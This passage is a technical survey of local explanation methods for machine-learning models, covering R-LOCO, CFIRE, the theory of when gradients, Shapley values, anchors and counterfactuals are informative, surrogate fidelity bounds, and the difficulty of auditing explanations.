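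Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for a region that is simpler to describe, a cube centred on the instance. How far the explanation applies is then a single number, the distance from the centre to each side. They propose reusing the explanation for every input inside the cube, which saves queries. But the most restrictive feature limits how far the cube extends along all the others. In the two-branch model, an instance with X1 = 1, X3 = 5 and Z = −0.001 would have a cube that extends only 0.001 in each direction, while a box could still cover the full range of X1 and X3.

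### Sharing scores with R-LOCO

A guaranteed box still belongs to one instance's surrogate. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, which divides all inputs into regions and gives every input in a region the same feature scores. They offer it in response to their theorem that Shapley values can credit features from parts of the model that an instance does not use.

R-LOCO builds on leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. It trains one predictor f₀ on all features and, for each feature j, another predictor f₋j on all the others. For a numerical outcome y, the importance of feature j to one record is

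Δ_j(x, y) = [(y − f₋j(x))² − (y − f₀(x))²] / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the outcome. Averaging Δ_j over the whole dataset gives ordinary LOCO, a global score.

R-LOCO instead represents each record by its list of importances, Δ₁ to Δ_p, where p is the number of features. A clustering algorithm groups records with similar lists, even if their feature values are far apart. The score of feature j in a cluster is the average of Δ_j over the records in that cluster.

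A new input has no importances of its own, because its outcome is unknown. R-LOCO therefore uses the input's feature values to assign it to the cluster whose members have the smallest total distance from it. As published, this rule favours small clusters. It would choose a cluster of 10 members at an average distance of 3, for a total of 30, over a cluster of 100 members at an average distance of 1, for a total of 100. Using the average distance would avoid the problem.

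Amoukou and Brunel work through a model that returns X1 + X2 when X6 is at most 0 and X3 + X4 otherwise, with six independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome y is the model's own output, and they leave out the division by σ². For a record on the first branch:

- Without X1, the best prediction is X2, so the importance of X1 is X1², which averages 1/3. The same holds for X2.
- Without X3, X4 or X5, the prediction does not change, so their importance is 0.
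- Without X6, the best prediction is the average of the two branches. The importance of X6 is (X1 + X2 − X3 − X4)² / 4, which also averages 1/3.

If the clustering separates the branches, all members of the first branch receive the scores (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3). The inactive features X3 and X4 score 0, and X6, which selects the branch, scores the same as X1. These scores do not have additive completeness because they sum to 1 whatever the prediction.

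Amoukou and Brunel state a theorem that if a cluster lies entirely within one linear region of the model, its scores do not depend on coefficients from any other region. The theorem is too broad as stated, because their proof covers only features that do not define the regions' boundaries. The score for X6 above, for example, depends on X3 and X4. If the model returned 2(X3 + X4) on the second branch, the score for X6 on the first would rise from 1/3 to 5/6. This dependence is reasonable for a feature that switches between branches. If a cluster includes records from other regions, the resulting error is proportional to their share of the cluster.

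### How well R-LOCO finds the active features

The researchers tested R-LOCO on this model and two others with known regions. The second model also has two branches, each with a linear, a squared and a square-root term. The third adds products of two features and has four regions. For each instance, they left out the features that select the region and counted how many of the other features active in that region were among the top-ranked ones. The last row gives the expected result of ranking the remaining features at random.

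| Method | Two linear branches | Two curved branches | Products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO clustering on feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| Random ranking | 40% | 33% | 50% |

R-LOCO did best on all three models, though it was only slightly better than chance on the third. The gap between its first two rows shows that clustering is the main source of error. The number of clusters mattered less. With 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters from the standard k-means algorithm, the score on the linear model stayed between 96% and 98%.

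Exact Shapley values should identify about 80% of the active features in the linear model, as calculated earlier, so the comparison probably overstates R-LOCO's lead. The test also suits R-LOCO because the correct answer is the set of features that have an effect in the region, which is the same for every member. If an instance has X1 = 0.02, X1 adds only 0.02 to its prediction. Ranking X1 low would describe that prediction fairly, but it counts as an error in the test.

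Amoukou and Brunel used boosted trees on two real datasets, Diabetes and California housing. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. On Diabetes, the features R-LOCO ranked highest caused the largest rise. On California housing, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, but another regional method, FDT, did slightly better when they set more features to zero. Clustering records by their SHAP values and averaging the values within each cluster did not improve on ordinary SHAP.

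R-LOCO is also fast once trained. On the California data, training took 33.5 seconds and explaining the test inputs took 0.03 seconds, compared with 20.7 seconds for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. R-LOCO therefore took longer than SHAP in total for this batch, but further explanations would take almost no time.

### A different question from the one LIME asks

LIME and Kernel SHAP measure how the target model's output responds to its inputs, whereas R-LOCO, in its general form, measures how much a feature helps to predict the true outcome. For example, if a bank's model ignores how long applicants have been in their jobs, R-LOCO can still give job length a high score if it would help to predict who repays. If the model's output depends strongly on a feature that has no bearing on repayment, R-LOCO can give that feature a score near zero. An applicant who asks why the model rejected them needs to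 know about that feature, not about job length.

The real-data test has the same bias. It scores explanations by the rise in error against true outcomes, which is close to R-LOCO's own definition of importance. A feature could change many predictions without making them less accurate on average, and a correct explanation of the model's output would score lower for including it.

In their synthetic tests, Amoukou and Brunel remove this difference by replacing the true outcomes with the target model's outputs. The scores then measure how much a feature helps to predict the model's output. But f₀ and f₋j are still newly trained predictors, and f₋j can make up for the missing feature by using others. Suppose the target model returns X1, and X2 is an exact copy of X1 in the data. A predictor without X1 can use X2 and predict equally well, so X1 scores zero even though it alone determines the output.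 The synthetic tests avoid this problem by using independent features.

R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, so an auditor who cannot query the model could still use it. Using a fixed table also avoids the impossible records that LIME's sampling can create, but it means R-LOCO cannot show how the model would respond to combinations of inputs missing from the data.

Training a single pair of predictors also leaves some uncertainty, because other predictors might be just as accurate but rely on different features. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (2026) addresses this by finding a stable neighbourhood around a point and then considering all near-optimal models within it.

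### Region size and detail about the instance

Giving every instance in a region the same scores hides the differences between them. In the model with two linear branches, suppose one instance has X1 = 0.9 and X2 = 0.05, and another has these values swapped. Both have X6 below 0 and a prediction of 0.95. Each prediction comes almost entirely from the feature with value 0.9, which has an individual importance of 0.81, compared with 0.0025 for the feature with value 0.05. With one region per branch, both instances receive 1/3 for each feature.

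The explanation also omits the direction of an effect. X1 = 0.9 raises the output and X1 = −0.9 lowers it, but both have the same importance because the errors are squared. A bank could tell applicants that income mattered for people like them, but not whether their own income helped.

Amoukou and Brunel reply that explanations of single points are unstable, and that a regional score has a clear meaning as the rise in error when a feature is missing. They also argue that if the importances within a cluster are nearly equal, their average describes every member well. For the linear model, they report that the variance within clusters averages only 0.002 across all records and features.

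This reply holds for small clusters but not for whole branches. The same average over a complete branch would be about 0.06, so their clusters must have been much finer than the model's two regions. Finer clusters keep more detail, but each average uses fewer records, and new inputs are harder to assign correctly.

The assignment problem can arise with a model that returns its only feature, f(x) = x. The importance of the feature is x², so clustering could put inputs at 0.9 and −0.9 in one cluster, with an importance of 0.81, and inputs at 0.1 and −0.1 in another, with an importance of 0.01. A new input at 0.8 has an importance of 0.64, but its average distance is 0.9 from the first cluster and 0.8 from the second. If the clusters were the same size, R-LOCO would assign the input to the second and give it a score of 0.01.

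Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed difference f₀(x) − f₋j(x) to each record's list before clustering. They propose this for a model where X2 raises the output on one branch and lowers it on the other, because the squared importances are the same on both branches and cannot separate them. In the example above, the sign would split 0.9 from −0.9, and the new input at 0.8 would join the cluster at 0.9. The members of a cluster would still share one score, but they would all have the same direction of effect.

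### Merging local explanations into rules

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines many local explanations into rules for the whole model. It runs a local explainer on a sample of records and keeps only the features that account for more than 1% of each record's total absolute score. For each predicted class, it looks for sets of features that are often important together, then draws the smallest box, in those features alone, around the records that share a set.

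If a box includes too many records from another class, a decision tree divides it into smaller ones. CFIRE then selects boxes one at a time, favouring those that cover many records not yet covered, until they cover the class. Each selected box becomes a rule. On data about blood donors, for example, one model's rules for predicting a donation required the last donation to be one to four months ago and the total amount given to be between 1,250 and 8,500.

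The researchers trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and tested the rules on records that CFIRE had not used. They compared CFIRE with two ways of combining anchors, one limited to the same number of rules and one that added rules until coverage stopped rising. Their main measure, F1, combines precision with the share of cases that the rules identify correctly, so wrong predictions and uncovered inputs both lower it. Each cell gives F1, precision and the average number of rules.

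| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, same number | Anchors, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.86 / 0.89 / 14 | 0.56 / 0.80 / 14 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 68 |
| Spam | 0.87 / 0.90 / 9 | 0.45 / 0.70 / 9 | 0.76 / 0.76 / 22 |
| Wine | 0.66 / 0.85 / 4 | 0.50 / 0.88 / 4 | 0.87 / 0.95 / 10 |
| Vehicle outlines | 0.55 / 0.61 / 19 | 0.57 / 0.72 / 19 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 37 |

Averaged over all 14 datasets, CFIRE reached an F1 of 0.79 with 14 rules. Unlimited anchors reached 0.81 with 29 rules, and the limited version reached 0.58. CFIRE's main advantage is therefore that it needs about half as many rules as unlimited anchors for a similar F1.

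Müller and colleagues do not report coverage separately, but it can be roughly estimated from F1 and precision. If the rules cover a share c of inputs with precision p, they identify about p × c of all cases correctly, and F1 is 2pc / (1 + c). By this estimate, CFIRE covers about 93% of inputs on the credit data but only 63% on the wine data. The researchers acknowledge that coverage could be better when there are more than two classes. One reason is that CFIRE's boxes never extend beyond the records that produced them.

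They use "completeness" in yet another sense, to mean that the rules include at least one for every class and are more precise than chance. CFIRE met this standard for 687 of the 700 networks. The limited set of anchors met it for only 136, often because it had no rule for one of the classes.

The merged rules contain even less information about an individual than R-LOCO's scores do. CFIRE discards the size and sign of every local score and keeps only whether the feature passed the 1% threshold. Two applicants in the same box receive the same rule, even if a small change would put one of them outside it.

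Merging also does not show which local explanation was right. For one network trained on the blood-donor data, CFIRE used the time since the last donation to predict a donation when it started from LIME's scores. It used the same feature to predict no donation when it started from Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's gradients. Both sets of rules had an F1 of about 0.90. CFIRE chooses between such sets by their accuracy on the input sample, but when two sets are almost equally accurate, their accuracy cannot show which features the network relied on.

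## What one explanation can reveal about other inputs

Havasi and colleagues' boxes show where a surrogate agrees with the target model, but finding a box takes hundreds of queries or more. Most people who receive an explanation cannot query the model. They have one prediction, one explanation, and what they already know about the kind of model involved. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what such a person can validly conclude about the model's output on any other input. They find that the person can conclude nothing from gradients, Shapley values, most anchors or most counterfactuals without also knowing that the model is simple in some specific way.

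### A definition of an informative explanation

Günther and colleagues represent a person's background knowledge as a class of functions F, such as all decision trees or all differentiable functions. The target model f is one member of F, but the person doesn't know which. Learning the prediction for the instance x narrows the class to the functions that make the same prediction, and learning the explanation E(f, x) narrows it again:

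F_predict = {g in F : g(x) = f(x)}

F_explain = {g in F : g(x) = f(x) and E(g, x) = E(f, x)}

Almost any explanation excludes at least one function, so a smaller class is not enough to make it useful. The definition therefore compares the lists of outputs that functions in F_predict and F_explain can produce on a random sample of n other inputs. An explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is a positive probability that F_predict can produce a list that F_explain cannot. If it is uninformative, then for practically every sample, every list that was possible after the prediction is still possible after the explanation.

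Learning a decision tree's gradient at one instance can rule out some trees without ruling out any possible outputs on the sample. The gradient at a typical instance is zero, and a person who learns this can rule out every tree with a split exactly at that instance. But moving such a split very slightly gives a tree with a zero gradient there and the same outputs on the whole sample.

### Why a gradient at one point excludes so little

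Suppose a person knows only that the target model f is differentiable, and then learns its prediction and gradient at x. Let g be any differentiable function with the same prediction at x. The sample is finite, so some small ball around x contains no other sample points. We can build a new function that equals f close to x, equals g outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. This function has the right prediction and gradient at x, and it matches g on every sample point. Since g was arbitrary, the gradient does not rule out any behaviour on the sample.

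A limit on the steepness of the model doesn't help. To change the slope of a function at x by an amount c, we can add the ripple

(1/k) · sin(k · c · (z − x))

and fade it out before it reaches any sample point. Its slope at x is c for every k, but its height is only 1/k. A large k therefore corrects the slope with a ripple too small to matter, and Günther and colleagues show that the result can stay within the limit on steepness. The same trick works on functions that never stray more than a tiny distance from a straight line. Such a function looks linear on any ordinary plot, but its gradient at a single point can have nothing to do with the slope of the line.

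The ripple does have one large quantity, its curvature, which reaches k · c². A limit on how fast the gradient can change therefore rules it out. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then every function g in F_explain satisfies

|g(z) − [f(x) + ∇f(x) · (z − x)]| ≤ (β/2) · |z − x|²

The expression in square brackets is the tangent at x, so the model must stay within a band around it that widens with the square of the distance from x. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions whose gradient and its rate of change are both bounded. Gradients are also informative for polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients, but not for polynomials in general.

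In the earlier example of f(x) = x² and the instance x = 1, the slope changes by 2 per unit, so β = 2 and the band extends (z − 1)² on either side of the tangent. A person who knows β can work out that the tangent is accurate to 0.1 within 0.316 of the instance, an interval we previously needed the formula for f to find. If we know only the prediction at x = 1 and that slopes are at most 6 in either direction, the output at z = 1.1 could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6. The gradient and β together narrow this to between 1.19 and 1.21.

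The limit can be informative even if it holds only near the instance and the model curves sharply elsewhere. Günther and colleagues also consider an explanation that consists of a gradient, a radius r and a number δ, with a guarantee that within r of the instance the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. An explainer that can only query the target model cannot prove this guarantee, because the gradient could always change faster between the queried points. The model's owner might be able to derive δ from the model's parameters.

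The theorem is about gradients at a point, which differ from LIME explanations with a positive width. For nearly linear functions, LIME reveals more about other inputs than a gradient does. If a one-feature model follows a straight line with ripples at most 0.01 high, a least-squares line fitted to evenly spread inputs within 0.5 of the instance has a slope within 0.03 of the underlying line's, which restricts the model's outputs far away. For differentiable functions in general, a wide surrogate probably reveals no more than a gradient, because its coefficients are weighted averages of the model's outputs, and narrow spikes between the sample points could give those averages almost any value.

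### Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals

Shapley values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though they depend on the target model's behaviour far from the instance. Günther and colleagues point out that, apart from the overall average, these values depend only on outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the instance. If the features are continuous, a random sample contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sample point in its own tiny leaf and give it any output without changing the scores at the instance.

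Feature scores remain uninformative about other inputs even when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the case that should suit them best. The score for feature j is then that feature's contribution at the instance minus its average contribution. A person learns the height of each function's curve at one point, relative to its average, but can't infer its height at other points if the curve can jump freely.

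The proof requires a continuous distribution. In a table such as the Adult census data, many columns are categorical, and most records share a sex or a level of education with the instance. The theorem doesn't cover such tables, and its proof would need changes to apply to them.

When features are strongly dependent, Shapley values can fail even for simple models. Suppose two columns record the same measurement, so both are always high or both low. The model returns 0.5 when both are high and −0.5 when both are low, and these cases are equally common. Kernel SHAP also uses the model's outputs for mixed records, where one column is high and the other low, even though such records never occur in practice.

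| Output when only the first is high | Output when only the second is high | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The scores in the table explain the output of 0.5 for a record with two high values. All three models make identical predictions for every real record, and all three sets of scores add up to 0.5. A person interested in real records learns nothing from the scores beyond the prediction itself. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for functions on a grid when all the data lie on the diagonal, but Shapley values are informative if the data cover the whole grid.

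Anchors with a precision below 100% are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions to the rule could be anywhere, including at every point in the sample. A perfect anchor is informative for trees of any depth because it fixes the predicted class throughout a region. The decision tree leaf that contains the instance is always a perfect anchor, but in a deep tree it may cover almost no other inputs.

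A counterfactual explanation shows what would change a decision by giving an input that the model assigns to a different class from the instance. By itself, it reveals the class of only that input, because a sufficiently flexible model could return to the original class right beside it. If the counterfactual is the closest one to the instance, every input closer to the instance must have the instance's class, however complex the model is. Practical search methods do not guarantee finding the closest one. A known limit on how quickly the model's output can change also gives information about nearby inputs. For example, if the output can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and is −0.2 at the counterfactual, it must be negative for every input less than 0.1 away from the counterfactual.

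### Certainty and probability

These results extend to any finite number of explanations, provided their anchors do not overlap. Even a thousand gradients from an unrestricted differentiable model would not exclude any behaviour on a new sample. This seems to contradict the common practice of averaging many local explanations to understand a whole model, but whether it does depends on what counts as excluding a behaviour.

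The definition counts a behaviour as excluded only if it is impossible. If an anchor has a precision of 95% and ten new inputs are drawn at random from those it covers, on average 9.5 of them have the predicted class, and the probability that none does is about one in ten trillion. Some tree in F_explain nevertheless gives all ten the other class, so the anchor is uninformative under the definition. People in the 2018 user study were usually right when they applied a single anchor, and no theorem here implies that they were just lucky. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to high-probability conclusions for future work.

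This objection is strongest for anchors, because an anchor's precision is a probability. Gradients and Shapley values come with no such probability, so a person who applies them to another input has neither certainty nor a known chance of being right.

The theorems apply to the class F, which describes what the recipient knows, rather than to particular models. An uninformative explanation of a tree can therefore become informative when the bank discloses the tree's depth. For trees of limited depth, gradients remain uninformative, but Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals become informative.

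However, the information may be very slight. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 leaves. The prediction for the instance uses one leaf, so such a tree can still match any outputs on 1,023 further inputs. A counterfactual uses another leaf and lowers the number to 1,022. This reduction satisfies the definition of informativeness but is of no practical use to an applicant. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, so their positive results do not by themselves show that an explanation is good. They also limit their claims to tabular data and leave text and language models to later research.

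### No surrogate fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from the explainer rather than the recipient. They treat an explanation as the simple function g that minimises the expected loss against f over a distribution of altered copies of the instance. They show that eight well-known explainers solve versions of this minimisation problem with a linear g.

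| Explainer | How it alters the instance | What the surrogate has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches features off, with more weight on small changes | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | switches features off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | treats one feature at a time | outputs |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds Gaussian noise of vanishing width | gradients |
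| Integrated Gradients | multiplies all features by a factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies all features by a factor close to 1 | gradients |

Two explainers can give different explanations of the same prediction without either being wrong, because they approximate the model over different inputs or with different loss functions.

Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the family G can achieve over the whole input space when approximating the model f. By the "no free lunch" theorem for local explanations, however well a surrogate from G fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). This follows because, by the definition of d(f, G), every surrogate in G has a loss at least that large at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains this input.

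On [−3, 3], the flat line at 4.5 has the smallest maximum error of any line fitted to the parabola. It is off by 4.5 at the centre and at both ends, so every line is off by at least 4.5 somewhere. The tangent at x = 1 is off by 16 at x = −3. A line fitted close to x = −3 would be much more accurate there and much less accurate at x = 1, so neither line is best in both neighbourhoods.

The bad neighbourhood can be anywhere in the input space, and in the example it is four units from the instance. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that local explanations are unreliable near the instance, though it is sometimes read that way. The theorem is also trivial when the surrogate family contains the target model, as it does once x² is added to the vocabulary, because d(f, G) is then zero. The result concerns the gap between the surrogate's vocabulary and the model, which a richer vocabulary narrows.

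Han and colleagues use the zero case as a test. If the target model is linear, a good explainer should recover it exactly, and one local explanation would then cover every input. For continuous data, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME do this. The other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the instance's value for that feature. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, they give 6, which holds only at that input, whereas Vanilla Gradients gives 2 for every input. Han and colleagues confirmed the pattern for a linear regression on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, using 100 test records.

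Switching features off can also miss an effect. The function sin(πx) is zero at x = 1 and at x = 0, the value that stands for "off". An explainer that compares only these two inputs will assign the feature no effect, although the output at x = 0.5 is 1.

In their last experiment, the researchers took a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, altered the features that each explainer ranked as least important, and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods that switch features off or scale them did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. The ranking thus depended on which alterations the test used, which has consequences for many of the comparisons between explainers. ReX and ABLE benefited in the same way from the alterations used in the comparisons described earlier.

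### Explanations fitted to a limited sample

LIME can draw as many altered inputs as compute allows, so it can fit the neighbourhood as closely as a linear model can. Explainers such as MAPLE instead fit all their surrogates to one fixed set of real records, which they reweight for each instance. This avoids impossible inputs, but a surrogate may fit the few records near its instance and fail on a new one. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on how much worse such surrogates can be on unseen data.

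They measure error in an unusual order. The standard approach picks an instance, explains it, and tests the surrogate on altered copies. Li and colleagues first draw a real input x, then a nearby point x′, and test on x the surrogate g_x′ that the explainer made for x′:

MNF = E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²]

Lower values of mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) are better, despite the name. When a neighbour shares an explanation with an applicant, MNF roughly measures how well that explanation predicts the applicant's own result. Because x is always a real input, a surrogate does not score better for fitting the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

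The theorem applies to a fixed target model and a sample of m records. Leaving out constants, it states that with high probability

MNF on unseen data ≤ MNF on the sample + ρ · R · ln m

R measures how flexible the surrogate family is, and for linear surrogates it typically shrinks as 1/√m. The disjointedness factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the m records overlap. It equals 1 if they are all identical and √m if none overlap. With no overlap, collecting more data does not improve the bound, because the growth in ρ cancels the decrease in R.

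In a simple intermediate case where every neighbourhood contains a share s of the data, Li and colleagues show that ρ is √(1/s). If each neighbourhood contains 1% of 10,000 records, ρ is 10. Multiplying ρ by 1/√m, which is 0.01, gives 0.1, or 1/√100, where 100 is the number of records in each neighbourhood. Each surrogate is therefore about as trustworthy as any regression on 100 records, even though the full sample is 100 times larger. Widening the neighbourhood adds records to each fit, which brings the error on the sample closer to the error on new data. But it also makes a curved model harder to fit with a line, which raises the first term of the bound.

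To test this, Li and colleagues trained neural networks on several standard regression datasets. They fitted linear surrogates to one half of the test data and scored them on the other half, over a range of Gaussian neighbourhood widths. In most of their plots, the gap between the errors on the two halves shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. The error on the fitting half rose steadily with the width, but the error on the unseen half always fell over some range before rising. Choosing the width that best fits the explainer's own sample would therefore make the neighbourhood too narrow.

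At some widths, ρ grew only as about m^0.2 and error did not rise sharply. At that rate, ten times as much data roughly halves the product of ρ and R. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, gives a suitable width as about one standard deviation of each feature.

Li and colleagues' guarantee about other inputs requires no limit on the target model's curvature or depth. It is compatible with the results of Günther and colleagues because the two start from different evidence. Li and colleagues assume that someone has measured the surrogates' error on a sample of real inputs. Their conclusion holds with high probability and concerns the average error, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular applicant's explanation. In Günther and colleagues' setting, the person has no measured error and wants certainty.

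The bound also requires the model to come from separate data; otherwise, it needs an extra term for the model's complexity. MAPLE does not minimise MNF directly, so the theorem covers it only to the extent that its usual fitting also keeps MNF low. For images and other data with many features, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

A developer can also train the target model so that local explanations fit it over wide neighbourhoods. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) proposes penalizing models during training when local linear explanations fit them badly. The penalty resembles a limit on how much the model can vary, applied only to the part of its behaviour that the linear explanation leaves out. Li and colleagues included networks trained this way and found that the penalty lowered MNF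 on every dataset. The penalty encourages smoothness near the training records but does not guarantee it, so it would not by itself provide the curvature limit that makes a gradient informative.

### What an auditor can check

People who receive explanations could pool them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) imagine a company that screens job applications with a classifier and might bias its explanations to make the process look fair. An auditor collects the applications, decisions and explanations of n random applicants. The auditor cannot submit new applications to the classifier or look inside it.

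Each explanation consists of a region R around the instance and a simple classifier g that should agree with the target model there. An anchor has this form, with a box as its region and a constant as its classifier. A local linear explanation also has this form if the provider states how far it extends. Shapley values come with no region, so the results don't cover them.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of real inputs in its region on which g and the target model disagree. For an anchor, this is one minus the precision under the data distribution. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that local loss corresponds directly to Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency. The auditor wants to estimate the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss above a chosen threshold γ.

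To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants inside the region where it applies. If that region covers one applicant in a million and the auditor has 10,000 applications, there is a 99% chance that no other application falls inside it. The auditor then has no other application that could contradict the explanation.

Let λ be the smallest coverage of any region that the explainer returns. By the main theorem, every auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time for some classifier and explainer, unless the number of applicants is at least roughly proportional to 1/λ. The proof uses boxes and constant classifiers, as Anchors does, so the failure doesn't require an unusual explainer. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't help either, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct random classifiers for which a few points per region give no information about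 whether the explanations are good overall.

They also prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of applicants of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

up to logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the final share. The auditor uses half of the applications to check the explanations given for the other half. Both bounds grow as 1/λ for small tolerances, so the coverage of the regions largely determines the cost of an audit.

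A separate example shows the link to the number of features. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. The explainer must use a linear classifier inside a ball. For a point on the outer sphere, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That limit is one input in 81 with five features, one in 19,683 with ten, and one in 1.2 billion with 20. In each case, an auditor would need about that many applicants to expect another one to fall inside the region.

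This exponential growth is specific to the example and does not apply to every model with many features. The researchers chose the gaps between the spheres to suit the number of dimensions, and they allowed only linear explanations. If explanations could use distance from the centre, one short rule would describe the classifier everywhere, and an auditor could check it with a small sample. The researchers argue that gradients and LIME are similarly local on images, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph probably gives little information about another. That is plausible, but they do not measure the coverage.

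Their conclusion that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" is stronger than their theorems support. An audit is feasible under their own upper bound when regions are large. For example, the stricter of the two anchors that Dasgupta and colleagues examined applied to 1,690 test records, enough to estimate its precision closely. A few very narrow explanations make λ tiny but should not prevent an audit, because the auditor only has to estimate a share of applicants to within ε₂.

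*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It studies how many labelled examples it takes to estimate the average label in the neighbourhood of each input, which for an anchor amounts to estimating its precision. This number depends on how many inputs one can choose so that none lies in another's neighbourhood. If every neighbourhood is the whole input space, a small sample is enough however complex the classifier is. If there are infinitely many separate neighbourhoods with mixed labels, no sample size is enough, even for someone who knows the classifier exactly, because the averages also depend on how common each input is.

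Bressan and colleagues also put an upper limit on the share of inputs with very small neighbourhoods. If no more than 50 inputs can be chosen so that none lies in another's neighbourhood, then at most 1% of inputs have neighbourhoods containing less than 0.01% of the data. Explanations are therefore easy to audit as a group when they overlap heavily, but can be almost impossible to check when they are made separately for each applicant.

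This changes if the auditor can query the model. The auditor can then generate points inside a box instead of waiting for applicants to fall there, so Havasi and colleagues' test needs no more points for a small box than for a large one. The generated points may not resemble real applicants, so the test cannot fully replace a sample of actual applicants. But it would expose an explanation that the company had made up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that giving auditors greater access to the model is the only way forward.
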